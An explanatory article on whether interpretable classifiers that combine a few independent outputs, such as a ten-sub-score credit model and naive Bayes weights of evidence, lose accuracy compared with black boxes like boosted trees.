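# Classifiers Built from a Few Independent Outputs, and Whether Interpretability Costs Accuracy

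## What the classifiers are and what the claim says

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. It might label a loan applicant as likely to repay or likely to default, a scan as tumour or no tumour, or an email as spam or not. Machine-learning classifiers learn to do this from past cases whose classes are known. Some go directly from the raw data to a decision using thousands or billions of fitted numbers. Others first compute a few intermediate results, each with its own meaning, and decide from those alone. Their decisions are easier to follow, but many people in machine learning believe that making a classifier easier to understand makes it less accurate.

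### A loan model and a boosted ensemble

Credit scoring has long used intermediate results. The FICO score, which many US lenders use, groups a borrower's data into five weighted categories: payment history (35%), size of debts (30%), age of the credit record (15%), recently opened credit (10%) and variety of credit types (10%). Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a machine-learning model with the same structure. It predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The data cover about 10,000 applications by homeowners for credit secured on their homes, with 23 variables per applicant.

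Chen and colleagues divided the 23 variables into ten groups by subject. One group holds three variables about the age of the applicant's credit accounts, another holds the record of late payments. For each group, a small table of points gives a probability of default from that group's variables alone. The model then combines the ten probabilities:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the sub-scores, the α's are their weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. No weight is negative, so a worse sub-score cannot improve the final result.

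Chen and colleagues also ran XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, on the same applications. Boosting grows a small decision tree, measures its errors, grows another tree to reduce them, and repeats this, typically for hundreds of rounds. The prediction is also a sum, in this case of the contributions from all the trees. But any tree can use any of the 23 variables, and each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so a loan officer could not put into words what the output of the 140th tree means.

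An *output* is a number or answer that one component produces about a case. The *combining rule* turns the outputs into the final decision. In the loan model, the outputs are the ten sub-scores, and the combining rule is a weighted sum with a threshold. Outputs can also be named features of an image, as in concept bottleneck models, or a language model's yes/no answers about a text.

The same outputs can lead to different decisions under different rules. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) gives a credit-card example with three yes/no outputs: heavy use of available credit, short employment and low age. A scorecard awards 5, 3 and 1 points for these and flags an applicant at 6 points or more. A tally counts the yeses and flags an applicant at two or more. An applicant with heavy credit use and short employment gets 8 points and a tally of 2, so both rules flag them.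 A young applicant with short employment and light credit use also has a tally of 2 but only 4 points, so only the tally flags them.

### Senses of "independent"

People often call such outputs independent, and the word can mean several things that have little to do with one another.

Outputs are *isolated* when the system computes each one without using the others. Typed decision models, which became prominent in September 2026 when the company TypeSafe released one called Jev, are a clear example. Such a model takes a text and several questions with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, define these models as evaluating each question without access to the answers to the rest. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, set a stricter requirement, that a question must get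 the same answer whether the user asks it alone or among twenty others. They build this in by preventing the parts of the network that process one question from accessing any other question. They do so for auditing, because nobody can check an answer by itself if it changes when somebody adds another question. TypeSafe promises the same of Jev, whose documentation, quoted in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), describes evaluation "in parallel and in isolation against the same state", where the state is the text. Most open designs use a simpler method and write a separate prompt for every question.

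*Source-disjoint* outputs read non-overlapping sets of input variables. The loan model's sub-scores are source-disjoint because each variable belongs to only one group. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, an earlier version of that work, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained the sub-scores both as separate classifiers and jointly with the final decision, and got almost identical results. The sub-scores are source-disjoint under either method, because the property depends only on which variables each one reads.

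*Conditionally independent* outputs carry no information about one another once the true class is known. Suppose 60% of defaulters have a late-payment flag and 50% have a heavy-debt flag. If the flags are independent among defaulters, 30% of defaulters will have both. If 45% have both, defaulters with a late-payment flag are more likely than other defaulters to have a heavy-debt flag, so the two flags partly repeat each other. Conditional independence also requires the flags to be independent among borrowers who repay.

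The terms are easy to confuse. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, call the answers of their typed decision model "conditionally independent given the input". Each answer position can read the text and all the questions but not the other answers, so for a fixed text the joint probability of the answers is the product of their separate probabilities. This is a weaker form of isolation than Antunes and colleagues require. Two answers may still be correlated across texts of the same class.

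None of these properties guarantees another. Isolated outputs may share both source and evidence. For example, "is the sender angry?" and "does the sender use insults?" depend on much the same words, even when each is asked separately about the same email. Source-disjoint outputs may still be dependent, because late payments and debt are recorded in different columns but tend to occur together. They may also fail to be isolated, because a designer may feed one sub-score into the component that computes the next. Conditional independence is a property of a population of cases. It can hold between outputs computed from the same document, or when one component receives another's output but does not use it.

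### What a person can understand

"Interpretability" has no agreed technical definition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas and distinguished three levels at which a person might understand how a model works.

*Simulatability* means that a person can use the input and the model's fitted numbers to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A model's size matters more than its type. A linear model with enough variables is not simulatable, and Lipton pointed out that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. Lumadjeng and colleagues show a loan-default equation that is fully visible but that hardly anyone could use, because it multiplies together 42 variables, each raised to its own fitted power.

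*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an explanation in ordinary terms. The 42-variable equation does better on this count, since each power shows the direction and strength of one named variable. But interpreting parts separately can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, make the general point that when inputs are correlated, a coefficient no longer adequately shows what its variable contributes.

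*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. We can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but we have no such guarantee for deep networks.

An earlier survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), nests the levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well. That doesn't seem to follow from Lipton's definitions, since a person can easily work through a tiny neural network with anonymised inputs by hand even if none of its parts means anything to them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each method one main level. It puts decision trees under simulatability, logistic regression under decomposability, and naive Bayes, which combines its inputs as if they were conditionally independent, under algorithmic transparency.

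The loan model does reasonably well at every level. Each sub-score is a probability of default based on one named subject. A patient person with a calculator could look up the points, convert the ten sums into probabilities and add them with their weights. When the sub-scores are trained separately, fitting each one is a standard regression problem with a single best solution. The boosted ensemble has hundreds of trees, which is too many to work through by hand, and few of them mean anything alone.

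An *interpretable model* is one whose workings a person can follow; otherwise, the model is a *black box*. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and co-author of the loan model, wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's decision that a separate method produces after training. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one case, and SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide a prediction among the input variables.

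Post-hoc explanations can mislead. Chen and colleagues give the example of a customer whose credit-score explanation might praise low credit use but warn about having fewer than five open accounts, leaving the customer unable to tell whether opening another account would help. Still, as Lipton noted, explaining a black box after the fact sacrifices no predictive performance, because the black box still makes the decisions. The claim that interpretability reduces accuracy therefore applies to interpretable models, not to black boxes explained post hoc.

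### Accuracy, AUC and the accuracy cost

Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. AUC is the probability that it scores a random positive case (here, a defaulter) above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, a classifier might give risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two borrowers who defaulted, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who repaid. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches one defaulter, misses the other and wrongly flags one borrower who repaid, so its accuracy is 3/5, or 0.6. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The defaulter at 0.9 scores above all three repayers and the one at 0.4 scores above two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises accuracy to 0.8 but does not change the AUC.

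Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a program that approves everybody is 95% accurate but has an AUC of only 0.5. About half the borrowers in the homeowner data default, so this is hardly a problem there. On this data, the ten-score model reached an accuracy of 0.738 and an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.732 and 0.800 for XGBoost. All four figures varied by 0.02 to 0.03 across the ten test splits, so the result is best read as a tie.

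The *accuracy cost* is the loss in predictive performance from using the best available interpretable model instead of the best available model of any kind, on the same task and data. "Any kind" includes interpretable models, so the cost is never negative. In the loan comparison, the interpretable model performed best by a narrow margin, so the measured cost is zero.

"Best available" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. The XGBoost figures above come from data in which Chen and colleagues had already cut each variable into yes/no ranges, a step they designed for their own model. On the original variables, XGBoost scored only 0.709 and 0.782. The loan model's lead in accuracy over that run is nearly five times its lead over the run reported above. Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of interpretable methods across 79 classification datasets, so a study that tries only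 one of them may well make the opposite mistake and overstate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

### Readings of the claim

"Interpretability costs accuracy" can be a statement of mathematics. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, treat interpretable models, such as decision trees of depth three, as a subset of all the models that a learner might choose. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, spell out the consequence. If H is the whole set and I the interpretable subset, then

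lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in I

because whatever is in I is also in H. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes the cost in similar terms, as a loss of expressivity, meaning the range of functions that a type of model can fit.

This inequality is certain, but it compares only the best model in each set. Training has to pick a model using a limited sample, and it generally picks a worse one. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a trained model's error into *approximation error*, the error of the best model in the set, and *estimation error*, the additional error of the model that training picked. Suppose the best black box errs on 10% of cases and the best interpretable model on 12%. With a few hundred training cases, estimation error might be 5 percentage points in the larger set of black boxes and only 2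 in the smaller set of interpretable models. The trained black box then errs on 15% of cases and the trained interpretable model on 14%, so the interpretable model is more accurate even though the inequality still holds.

Read as an empirical regularity, the claim is that more accurate types of model tend to be less interpretable on real tasks. Mumuni and Mumuni chart the main families this way, with rules and linear models at one end and deep networks at the other, and add that simple models are competitive on simpler problems. Individual studies can measure the gap. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, treats it as well known that interpretability reduces accuracy and examines where the loss occurs. The gap to XGBoost was modest, close to zero for some groups of kidneys and larger for others. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable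 Model for Tabular Data* (2026) cites Rudin's view that the trade-off is often unnecessary, but its own compact model closes much, not all, of the accuracy gap, with 14 to 28 times fewer fitted components than the boosted models it was compared with.

The claim is also given as advice to choose a black box when accuracy matters most, and to accept some loss of accuracy when someone has to understand the decision. The other two readings don't support this advice on their own. A practitioner also needs to know the accuracy gap on the task at hand, how much harm a wrong decision would do, and how much harm could come from a decision that nobody can check. Lipton cautioned that a desire for transparency should be justified before anyone gives up predictive power for it, and should not merely reflect an institution's bias against new methods. The physics paper recommends the most interpretable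 model that is just expressive enough for the question, which assumes that one can tell when a model is expressive enough.

Researchers hold broadly three views on whether making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. Some think it does, because hard tasks need complex models that people cannot follow. Rudin and others argue that the loss can usually be avoided by putting enough effort into building an interpretable model. Others think there is no single trade-off, because the size and even the existence of a gap in accuracy depend on the data, the task and the meaning of "interpretable".

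## Why a decision resting on a few independent outputs is easier to explain

In a weighted sum, the size of each term does not depend on the others, so a person can read the terms one at a time. Some designers combine outputs with a sum for that reason alone. There is a stronger reason to do so when the outputs are conditionally independent, because a sum is then the correct way to combine them on the log-odds scale.

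### Adding up evidence

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, of whom 100 defaulted and 900 repaid. Before anyone reads a new application, the probability of default is 10%, so the odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment) are 1 to 9. Three components each output yes or no to a question about the new applicant.

| Output | Yes among 100 defaulters | Yes among 900 repayers | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Likelihood ratio of a no |
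|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 90 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Heavy debt | 50 | 150 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Long credit record | 30 | 540 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

The *likelihood ratio* of an answer is its frequency among defaulters divided by its frequency among repayers. Late payments appear in the records of 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers, so a yes to late payments has a ratio of 6. A long credit record is half as common among defaulters as among repayers, so its ratio is 0.5.

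Bayes' theorem relates these ratios to the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | default) / P(evidence | repayment)

For an applicant with three yeses, the lender needs to know how common that combination is in each class. If the outputs are conditionally independent, the lender can multiply their individual rates. The combination occurs in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9% of defaulters and in 0.1 × 1/6 × 0.6 = 1% of repayers. The ratio of these two rates is 9, which is also the product of the three outputs' separate ratios, 6 × 3 × 0.5. Prior odds of default of 1 to 9 therefore become 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. In head counts, nine past defaulters and nine past repayers fit the applicant's description.

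Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + log LR₃

where LR₁ to LR₃ are the three likelihood ratios. I. J. Good (1985), in *Weight of Evidence*, called the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the weight of the evidence, and put the formula into words as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Good had worked with Alan Turing, who scored evidence this way in 1941 while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Their unit was the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, which Good thought was about the smallest weight that human judgment can detect. In decibans the applicant starts at −9.54. The three answers contribute 7.78, 4.77 and −3.01, and the total is zero, or even odds.

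Good also gave a reason for using only this measure. The weight of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The final probability should depend only on that weight and the initial probability. The weight must then be a function of the likelihood ratio. If weights must also add, that function must be the logarithm, apart from the choice of unit.

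Throws of a die meet the independence condition exactly. In Good's example, the task is to tell a fair die from a loaded one that lands on six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, which is about 3 decibans. Every other throw multiplies the odds by 4/5, or about −1 deciban. A person needs only the number of sixes and the number of other throws to work out the total in decibans.

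Few real outputs are this independent, but a naive Bayes classifier uses the same formula anyway. It estimates one ratio per answer from past cases and adds the logarithms. Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, built such classifiers for three medical datasets. They turned each continuous measurement, such as blood glucose, into a yes/no answer by choosing the cut-off with the strongest statistical link to the diagnosis. A clinician can then reproduce a prediction from a printed table with basic arithmetic. The AUC was 0.800 for diabetes, 0.984 for breast cancer and 0.919 for heart disease. Doctors seem to like this format. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, cite a 1990 report that doctors found naive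 Bayes intuitive and easy to understand.

### What a person can do with the sum

The lender can state each contribution separately. "Late payments are six times as common among defaulters" applies to every applicant with late payments, whatever their debts or credit record. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) proposes explaining classifiers this way, and gives the example of a doctor who says that a fever is twice as likely in a patient with flu as in one without. It also cites evidence from neuroscience that log-odds are a natural unit in human thinking. Only experiments with readers can show whether such explanations help them.

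Changes in probability are harder to state separately because they depend on the order in which the lender considers the outputs. Late payments raise the applicant's probability of default by 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40%, if the lender considers them first, and by almost 36 points, from 14.3% to 50%, if the lender considers them last. In both cases they multiply the odds of default by 6. Good objected on similar grounds to measuring evidence by differences in probability. Rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to certainty are equal, but the second requires far stronger evidence.

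The lender can work out how the probability would change without one of the outputs by doing one subtraction. If the late-payment answer is unknown, the lender takes 7.78 decibans off the total, which lowers the odds to 1 to 6 and the probability to 14.3%. If the answer is known to be no, the lender instead replaces the ratio of 6 with 0.44, and the probability falls to 6.9%. Garcia and colleagues used the subtraction for patients with missing measurements in the diabetes data. Their classifier leaves out the missing terms and adds up the rest.

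A faulty component is also easier to find and repair. The late-payment component flags 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers, and an auditor can check both rates against past cases without running the rest of the system. Suppose a database change makes the component also flag people who paid a day late, so that it now flags 30% of repayers. If it still flags 60% of defaulters, its ratio falls from 6 to 2. Updating the ratio lowers the applicant's probability of default from 50% to 25%, and the lender does not have to retrain anything else. In a boosted ensemble, by contrast, changing one tree leaves the later trees correcting errors that may no longer exist.

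### The size of the explanation

Naive Bayes has two ratios for each yes/no output, one for each answer, but the sum needs only one weight per output. The lender can add the log ratios for every "no" into a constant, called the intercept, and make each weight the log ratio for "yes" minus the log ratio for "no". For late payments the weight is log(6/0.44), so changing the answer from no to yes multiplies the odds by 13.5. Five yes/no outputs therefore need six numbers, five weights and an intercept.

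An unrestricted combining rule can give a different probability to every combination of answers. Five outputs have 2⁵ = 32 combinations and ten have 1,024, whereas a sum of ten outputs needs only 11 numbers. A person could read a table with 32 cells, but the lender would have trouble filling it in. With 100 past defaulters, each cell would contain about three on average, and many would contain none.

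Agarwal and Hudson (2017), in *Probability Series Expansion Classifier that is Interpretable by Design*, tried to use combinations of features and still explain the result. Their classifier averages the probabilities measured for single features and for combinations. Keeping every combination would make the model grow exponentially, so beyond pairs they kept only a selection. In a test that predicted the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes, the classifier matched a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, at 96.8% accuracy. For one Democrat whom it misclassified as a Republican, Agarwal and Hudson listed the six most influential combinations, each of two to four votes, which together carried 36% of the total weight. A reader would have to go further down the list to account for the other 64%, and many of the same votes recur in different combinations.

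A short sum can be hard to find even when one exists. Nock (2002), in *Inducing Interpretable Voting Classifiers without Trading Accuracy for Simplicity*, studied small committees of rules. Each rule that applies to a case votes for a class, votes against it or abstains, and the classifier adds up the votes. A person can read the rules in any order, unlike the branches of a decision tree. Nock proved that finding the smallest committee consistent with the training data is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Nock's algorithm therefore used shortcuts to look for small committees, without a guarantee of finding the smallest.

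### Interactions and the division of credit

Two outputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose a second lender's rule multiplies the odds of default by 4 for late payments alone, by 2 for heavy debt alone and by 32 for both, relative to an applicant with neither. Without an interaction, the factor for both would be 8.

The share of the 32 that belongs to late payments now depends on whether we count them before or after debt, and nothing in the rule makes either order more correct. If we count late payments first, they account for a factor of 4, which leaves 8 for debt. If we count debt first, it accounts for a factor of 2, which leaves 16 for late payments.

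The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, settles the matter by averaging over all the orders in which the outputs could be counted. For output *i* among *n* outputs it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here S runs over every set of outputs that could come before *i*, and v(S) is the score when only those outputs count. The fraction is the share of orders in which the outputs in S, and no others, come before *i*. Averaged on the log scale, late payments get a factor of 8 and debt gets 4, which multiply to 32. But neither factor is the effect of changing one output alone. Removing late payments divides this applicant's odds by 16 and would divide them by 4 for somebody without heavy debt, but it wouldn't divide anyone's odds by 8.

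When the score is a plain sum, output *i* adds the same amount whatever set S came before it, so every difference in the formula equals the term for output *i*, and so does their average. SHAP usually measures contributions from an average case, so it reports the term minus its average. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, use this property to show that a computer can quickly find the Shapley values of many additive scores, under the common assumption that the inputs are independent.

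The reduction applies to the score but not to the final yes/no decision, because the threshold makes the outputs interact. In the credit-card scorecard that awards 5 points for heavy credit use, 3 for short employment and 1 for low age, an applicant with all three has 9 points, and the threshold is 6. The Shapley values of the score, measured from zero, are 5, 3 and 1. For the decision, an output's Shapley value is the fraction of the six possible orders in which adding it first brings the total to at least 6. Credit use does so in four orders, and employment and age in one each, so the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Employment has three times as many points as age but the same Shapley value, because either one is enough for a heavy credit user to reach the threshold. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz prove that computing Shapley values for such decisions is intractable in general, even where those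 of the underlying score are easy to compute. An explanation of an additive model is therefore simplest if it reports the score and the threshold separately.

### When outputs repeat one another

A combining rule without interactions can still mislead if the outputs are dependent. Suppose the first lender adds a fourth component that records whether the applicant has ever missed a due date, and its output always matches the late-payment output. Naive Bayes then counts the ratio of 6 twice. The product becomes 6 × 6 × 3 × 0.5 = 54, the odds become 6 to 1, and the probability of default rises from 50% to 85.7%, although the lender has learned nothing new. An auditor who checked each ratio separately would find all four correct.

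Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, gave the general rule for two pieces of evidence:

W(H : E₁ and E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ | E₁)

The second weight is conditional on the first piece of evidence. If E₂ only repeats E₁, its conditional weight is zero, so the same evidence is not counted twice. Good's example was a criminal trial, in which jurors should not count the charge itself as evidence, because the evidence presented in court overlaps with the reasons for the charge. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) extends the rule to any number of pieces, with each weight conditional on all the earlier ones.

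The conditional rule gives the right total, but the size of each term depends on the order in which the terms are counted, as it did with an interaction. Suppose 45 of the 100 defaulters have both late payments and heavy debt, and so do 45 of the 900 repayers. The combination then has a ratio of 9, and someone with both has even odds of defaulting. Naive Bayes would multiply the separate ratios, 6 for late payments and 3 for heavy debt, to get 18, and put the odds at 2 to 1. Under the conditional rule, if the lender counts late payments first, their factor is 6 and the factor for debt is 1.5. If the lender counts debt first, both factors are 3.

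Many classifiers, such as logistic regression, fit all their weights jointly, which accounts for some of the overlap. Each output's weight then describes its effect when the others stay fixed, and it can differ from the output's own ratio in size and even in sign. The following population differs from the previous one only in the overlap. As before, 60 defaulters and 90 repayers have late payments, and 50 defaulters and 150 repayers have heavy debt.

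| Applicants | Defaulters | Repayers | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, heavy debt | 48 | 81 | 37% |
| Late payments, no heavy debt | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| No late payments, heavy debt | 2 | 69 | 3% |
| No late payments, no heavy debt | 38 | 741 | 5% |

Overall, 25% of applicants with heavy debt default, compared with about 6% of the rest. But among late payers, those with heavy debt default less often, and the same is true among people who pay on time. Heavy debt looks risky on its own mainly because most late payers have it. Naive Bayes gives it a positive weight, and logistic regression gives it a negative one. Both weights are correct, since the first describes debt considered alone and the second describes debt once payment history is known. But an applicant who reads "heavy debt: lowers risk" will probably take it as advice to borrow more. The ten-score loan model forbids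 negative weights, so in this population it would give debt a weight of zero. This avoids the odd advice but hides the fact that debt is a warning sign when nothing else is known.

Strong correlation between outputs also makes their fitted weights unstable. If two outputs almost always agree, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 3 and −1 give nearly the same prediction for nearly every case. The few cases where the outputs disagree determine which weights training produces, so a new sample of applicants may change the explanation while hardly changing the classifier's decisions. The breast-cancer data that Garcia and colleagues used has 30 variables, including the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, each in three versions. Separate weights on all nine are unlikely to mean much. Removing duplicate outputs, or merging them into one, improves the explanation more than reporting the weights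 carefully.

### Why naive Bayes often picks the right class anyway

Double counting distorts a probability, but it changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. Suppose the lender knows only that an applicant has late payments and heavy debt, which are conditionally independent. The odds of default are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Counting late payments twice raises the probability to 92%, but with a threshold of 50%, the classifier predicts "default" either way. If the lender knows only about the late payments, the correct probability is 40%, and double counting raises it to 80%, so the classifier wrongly predicts "default".

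In a short earlier paper, *Beyond Independence* (1996), Domingos and Pazzani drew the same distinction between choosing a class and estimating its probability. In their 1997 article, they worked out the conditions under which naive Bayes chooses the best class, which are far broader than conditional independence. For example, naive Bayes can learn a rule such as "yes if all of these features are present", even though such a rule makes the features dependent within a class.

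Domingos and Pazzani also compared naive Bayes with three leading methods of the time on 28 datasets. Its average accuracy was 79.1%, against 77.2% for C4.5, a widely used program for growing decision trees. It was more accurate than C4.5 on 19 datasets and less accurate on nine. Naive Bayes did better than all three other methods on heart ultrasound data, even though the average dependence between pairs of features was 0.450, where zero means none. On chess endgames the average was only 0.015, but naive Bayes came last, with 88.0% accuracy against 99.2% for C4.5. So the amount of pairwise dependence is a poor guide to how often naive Bayes will be wrong. The comparison predates modern boosted trees, so it is little evidence of how naive Bayes would fare against them.

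A classifier can choose the correct class and still give a wrong explanation. When its outputs repeat the same evidence, they push the probability too far towards 0 or 1, and people who read it will be too confident. This matters in medicine, where a doctor may treat a 60% risk differently from a 95% risk. Garcia and colleagues therefore passed their classifiers' probabilities through a fitted curve, which brought them closer to the observed frequencies in all three datasets. Such a curve adjusts only the total, so a patient who asked for the separate terms would still see the same evidence counted more than once.

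### How hard explanations are to compute

So far the outputs themselves have been the material of the explanation. A stricter test is to ask which of the original inputs led to the decision. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how long a computer needs to answer such questions about ensembles, meaning classifiers that combine the votes of several members. "Explaining" a decision here means answering one of five precisely defined questions about it. The scorecard applicant with 9 points can illustrate them:

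- Does a given set of inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? Heavy credit use and short employment do, because they already make 8 points.
- What is the smallest set that guarantees it? Two inputs, since none reaches 6 points alone.
- What is the smallest number of inputs whose change could reverse it? One, because without heavy credit use only 4 points remain.
- If some inputs stay fixed, what share of the possible values of the others preserves the decision? With heavy credit use fixed, three of the four combinations do.
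- What is the Shapley value of each input?

The answers are easy to find with three inputs. Bassan and colleagues call a type of model computationally interpretable for a given question if an algorithm can answer that question quickly for any model of that type, however many inputs it has. For a single linear model, the first three questions are easy in this sense. The last two are already hard, although they become manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, as in a scorecard.

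The guarantee question and the smallest-change question are intractable even for an ensemble of two linear models. The proof for the smallest guaranteeing set uses five. If the number of decision trees is fixed, however, an algorithm can answer four of the five questions in a time that grows manageably with the size of the trees. The exception is finding the smallest guaranteeing set, which is hard even for one tree. The number of trees matters because the algorithms may have to work through every combination of leaves, the end points of the trees. Two trees with eight leaves each have 64 combinations, while ten such trees have over a billion. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when people will need explanations.

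Two linear models can be harder to explain together than two trees, even though linear models are among the simplest. The proof uses a list of whole numbers, each of which an input can switch on or off, and a target, say 8. One linear model outputs yes when the total of the chosen numbers is below 8, and the other outputs yes when it is above 8. The ensemble outputs yes if either model does, so it outputs no only when the total is exactly 8. Checking whether it outputs yes for every input therefore means checking whether any selection adds up to exactly 8. With 3, 5 and 9 it is easy to spot 3 + 5, but for a long list of large numbers this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

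This proof depends on both members reading all the same inputs with opposite weights. If each linear member read separate inputs, no input could raise one member's score and lower another's. A computer could then find each member's highest and lowest possible scores separately, by setting each input to its most or least favourable value, and combine the results. The first three questions would again be easy for any number of linear members, but the other two would remain hard because they are hard even for one linear model. The result is therefore a reason for caution about outputs that share inputs, but it does not extend to source-disjoint outputs such as the ten sub-scores in the loan model.

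Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz reach a compatible result for additive models in which each term uses a single variable of its own. When each variable has only a few possible values, the first three questions are easy even if the terms are neural networks, because a computer can try every value. When a variable can take a very wide range of values, the questions become hard for neural-network terms, because finding such a network's highest and lowest outputs is hard. Bassan and colleagues recommend dividing variables into ranges, as Garcia and colleagues did with their medical measurements.

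It is still easy to explain how a decision follows from a few outputs. Two yes-or-no votes have only four combinations, and anyone can list what the ensemble does with each. But when outputs share inputs, some combinations may never occur. In the subset-sum example, nobody can tell quickly whether both members could ever vote no. A "what if" question that changes one output and holds the other fixed might therefore describe an impossible case.

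### Where the explanation stops

The main limit of these explanations is that they don't cover how each output was produced. "Late payments: yes" might come from a simple search of the applicant's records or from a large neural network that reads bank statements. It adds 7.78 decibans either way, so an applicant can't learn from the sum why the answer was yes.

The lender can still measure how reliable a black-box component is, but a measured ratio is an average over many people. Suppose the late-payment component flags 60% of defaulters in every group, but wrongly flags 5% of salaried repayers and 30% of self-employed ones. If a fifth of repayers are self-employed, the component wrongly flags 10% of repayers overall. The overall ratio is then 6, as in the original table, although it is 12 for salaried applicants and 2 for self-employed ones. The explanation would look just as clear as before,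 but it would give a self-employed applicant with three yeses a figure of 50%, when the correct figure is 25% if everything else is the same for both groups.

Components that produce a number instead of a yes or no must also be calibrated. If a component's output means that its evidence multiplies the odds of default by six, then that output should be six times as common among defaulters as among repayers. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) explains that a model's log-likelihood ratio can be read as a weight of evidence only if it is calibrated in this way. The lender can test calibration on past cases too. However, a component can be perfectly calibrated without measuring what its name suggests. For example, one labelled "late payments" could be relying on the applicant's postcode.

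## The view that interpretability costs accuracy

The statistician Leo Breiman gave an influential statement of this view in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), writing that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" in prediction. Breiman had helped develop decision trees and then random forests, which classify a case by a vote among many trees. He gave a single tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave a forest an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because hardly anyone could trace how 100 trees arrived at a vote.

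Breiman based his grades for interpretability on experience. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal cases and showed a large decision tree to a meeting of Colorado judges. One branch separated District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people there were dragging their feet.

The grades for prediction were based on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all of them. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. Four of the datasets came from an earlier comparison of 18 classifiers, including neural networks and linear methods. The forest would have ranked first on all four, while the next best classifier had an average rank of 7.3.

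This is good evidence that forests predict better than single trees, but weaker evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy, because that depends on the best interpretable model anyone could have built for each dataset. Breiman's consulting work shows how much effort can matter. To detect chlorine in chemical compounds, Breiman studied how chlorine appears in the measurements and wrote 1,500 yes/no questions about them. A decision tree that used these questions was 95% accurate. Breiman also observed that many different models often have nearly the same error. People who doubt the trade-off later used this observation to argue that some of those models are probably simple.

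The view reached a wider audience in August 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for proposals on explainable AI. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. It supported this with a short history but no measurements. Early AI systems applied logical rules to readable symbols and could list their steps, but they were expensive to build and failed easily outside the cases they were built for. Machine learning systems worked better but were harder to explain.

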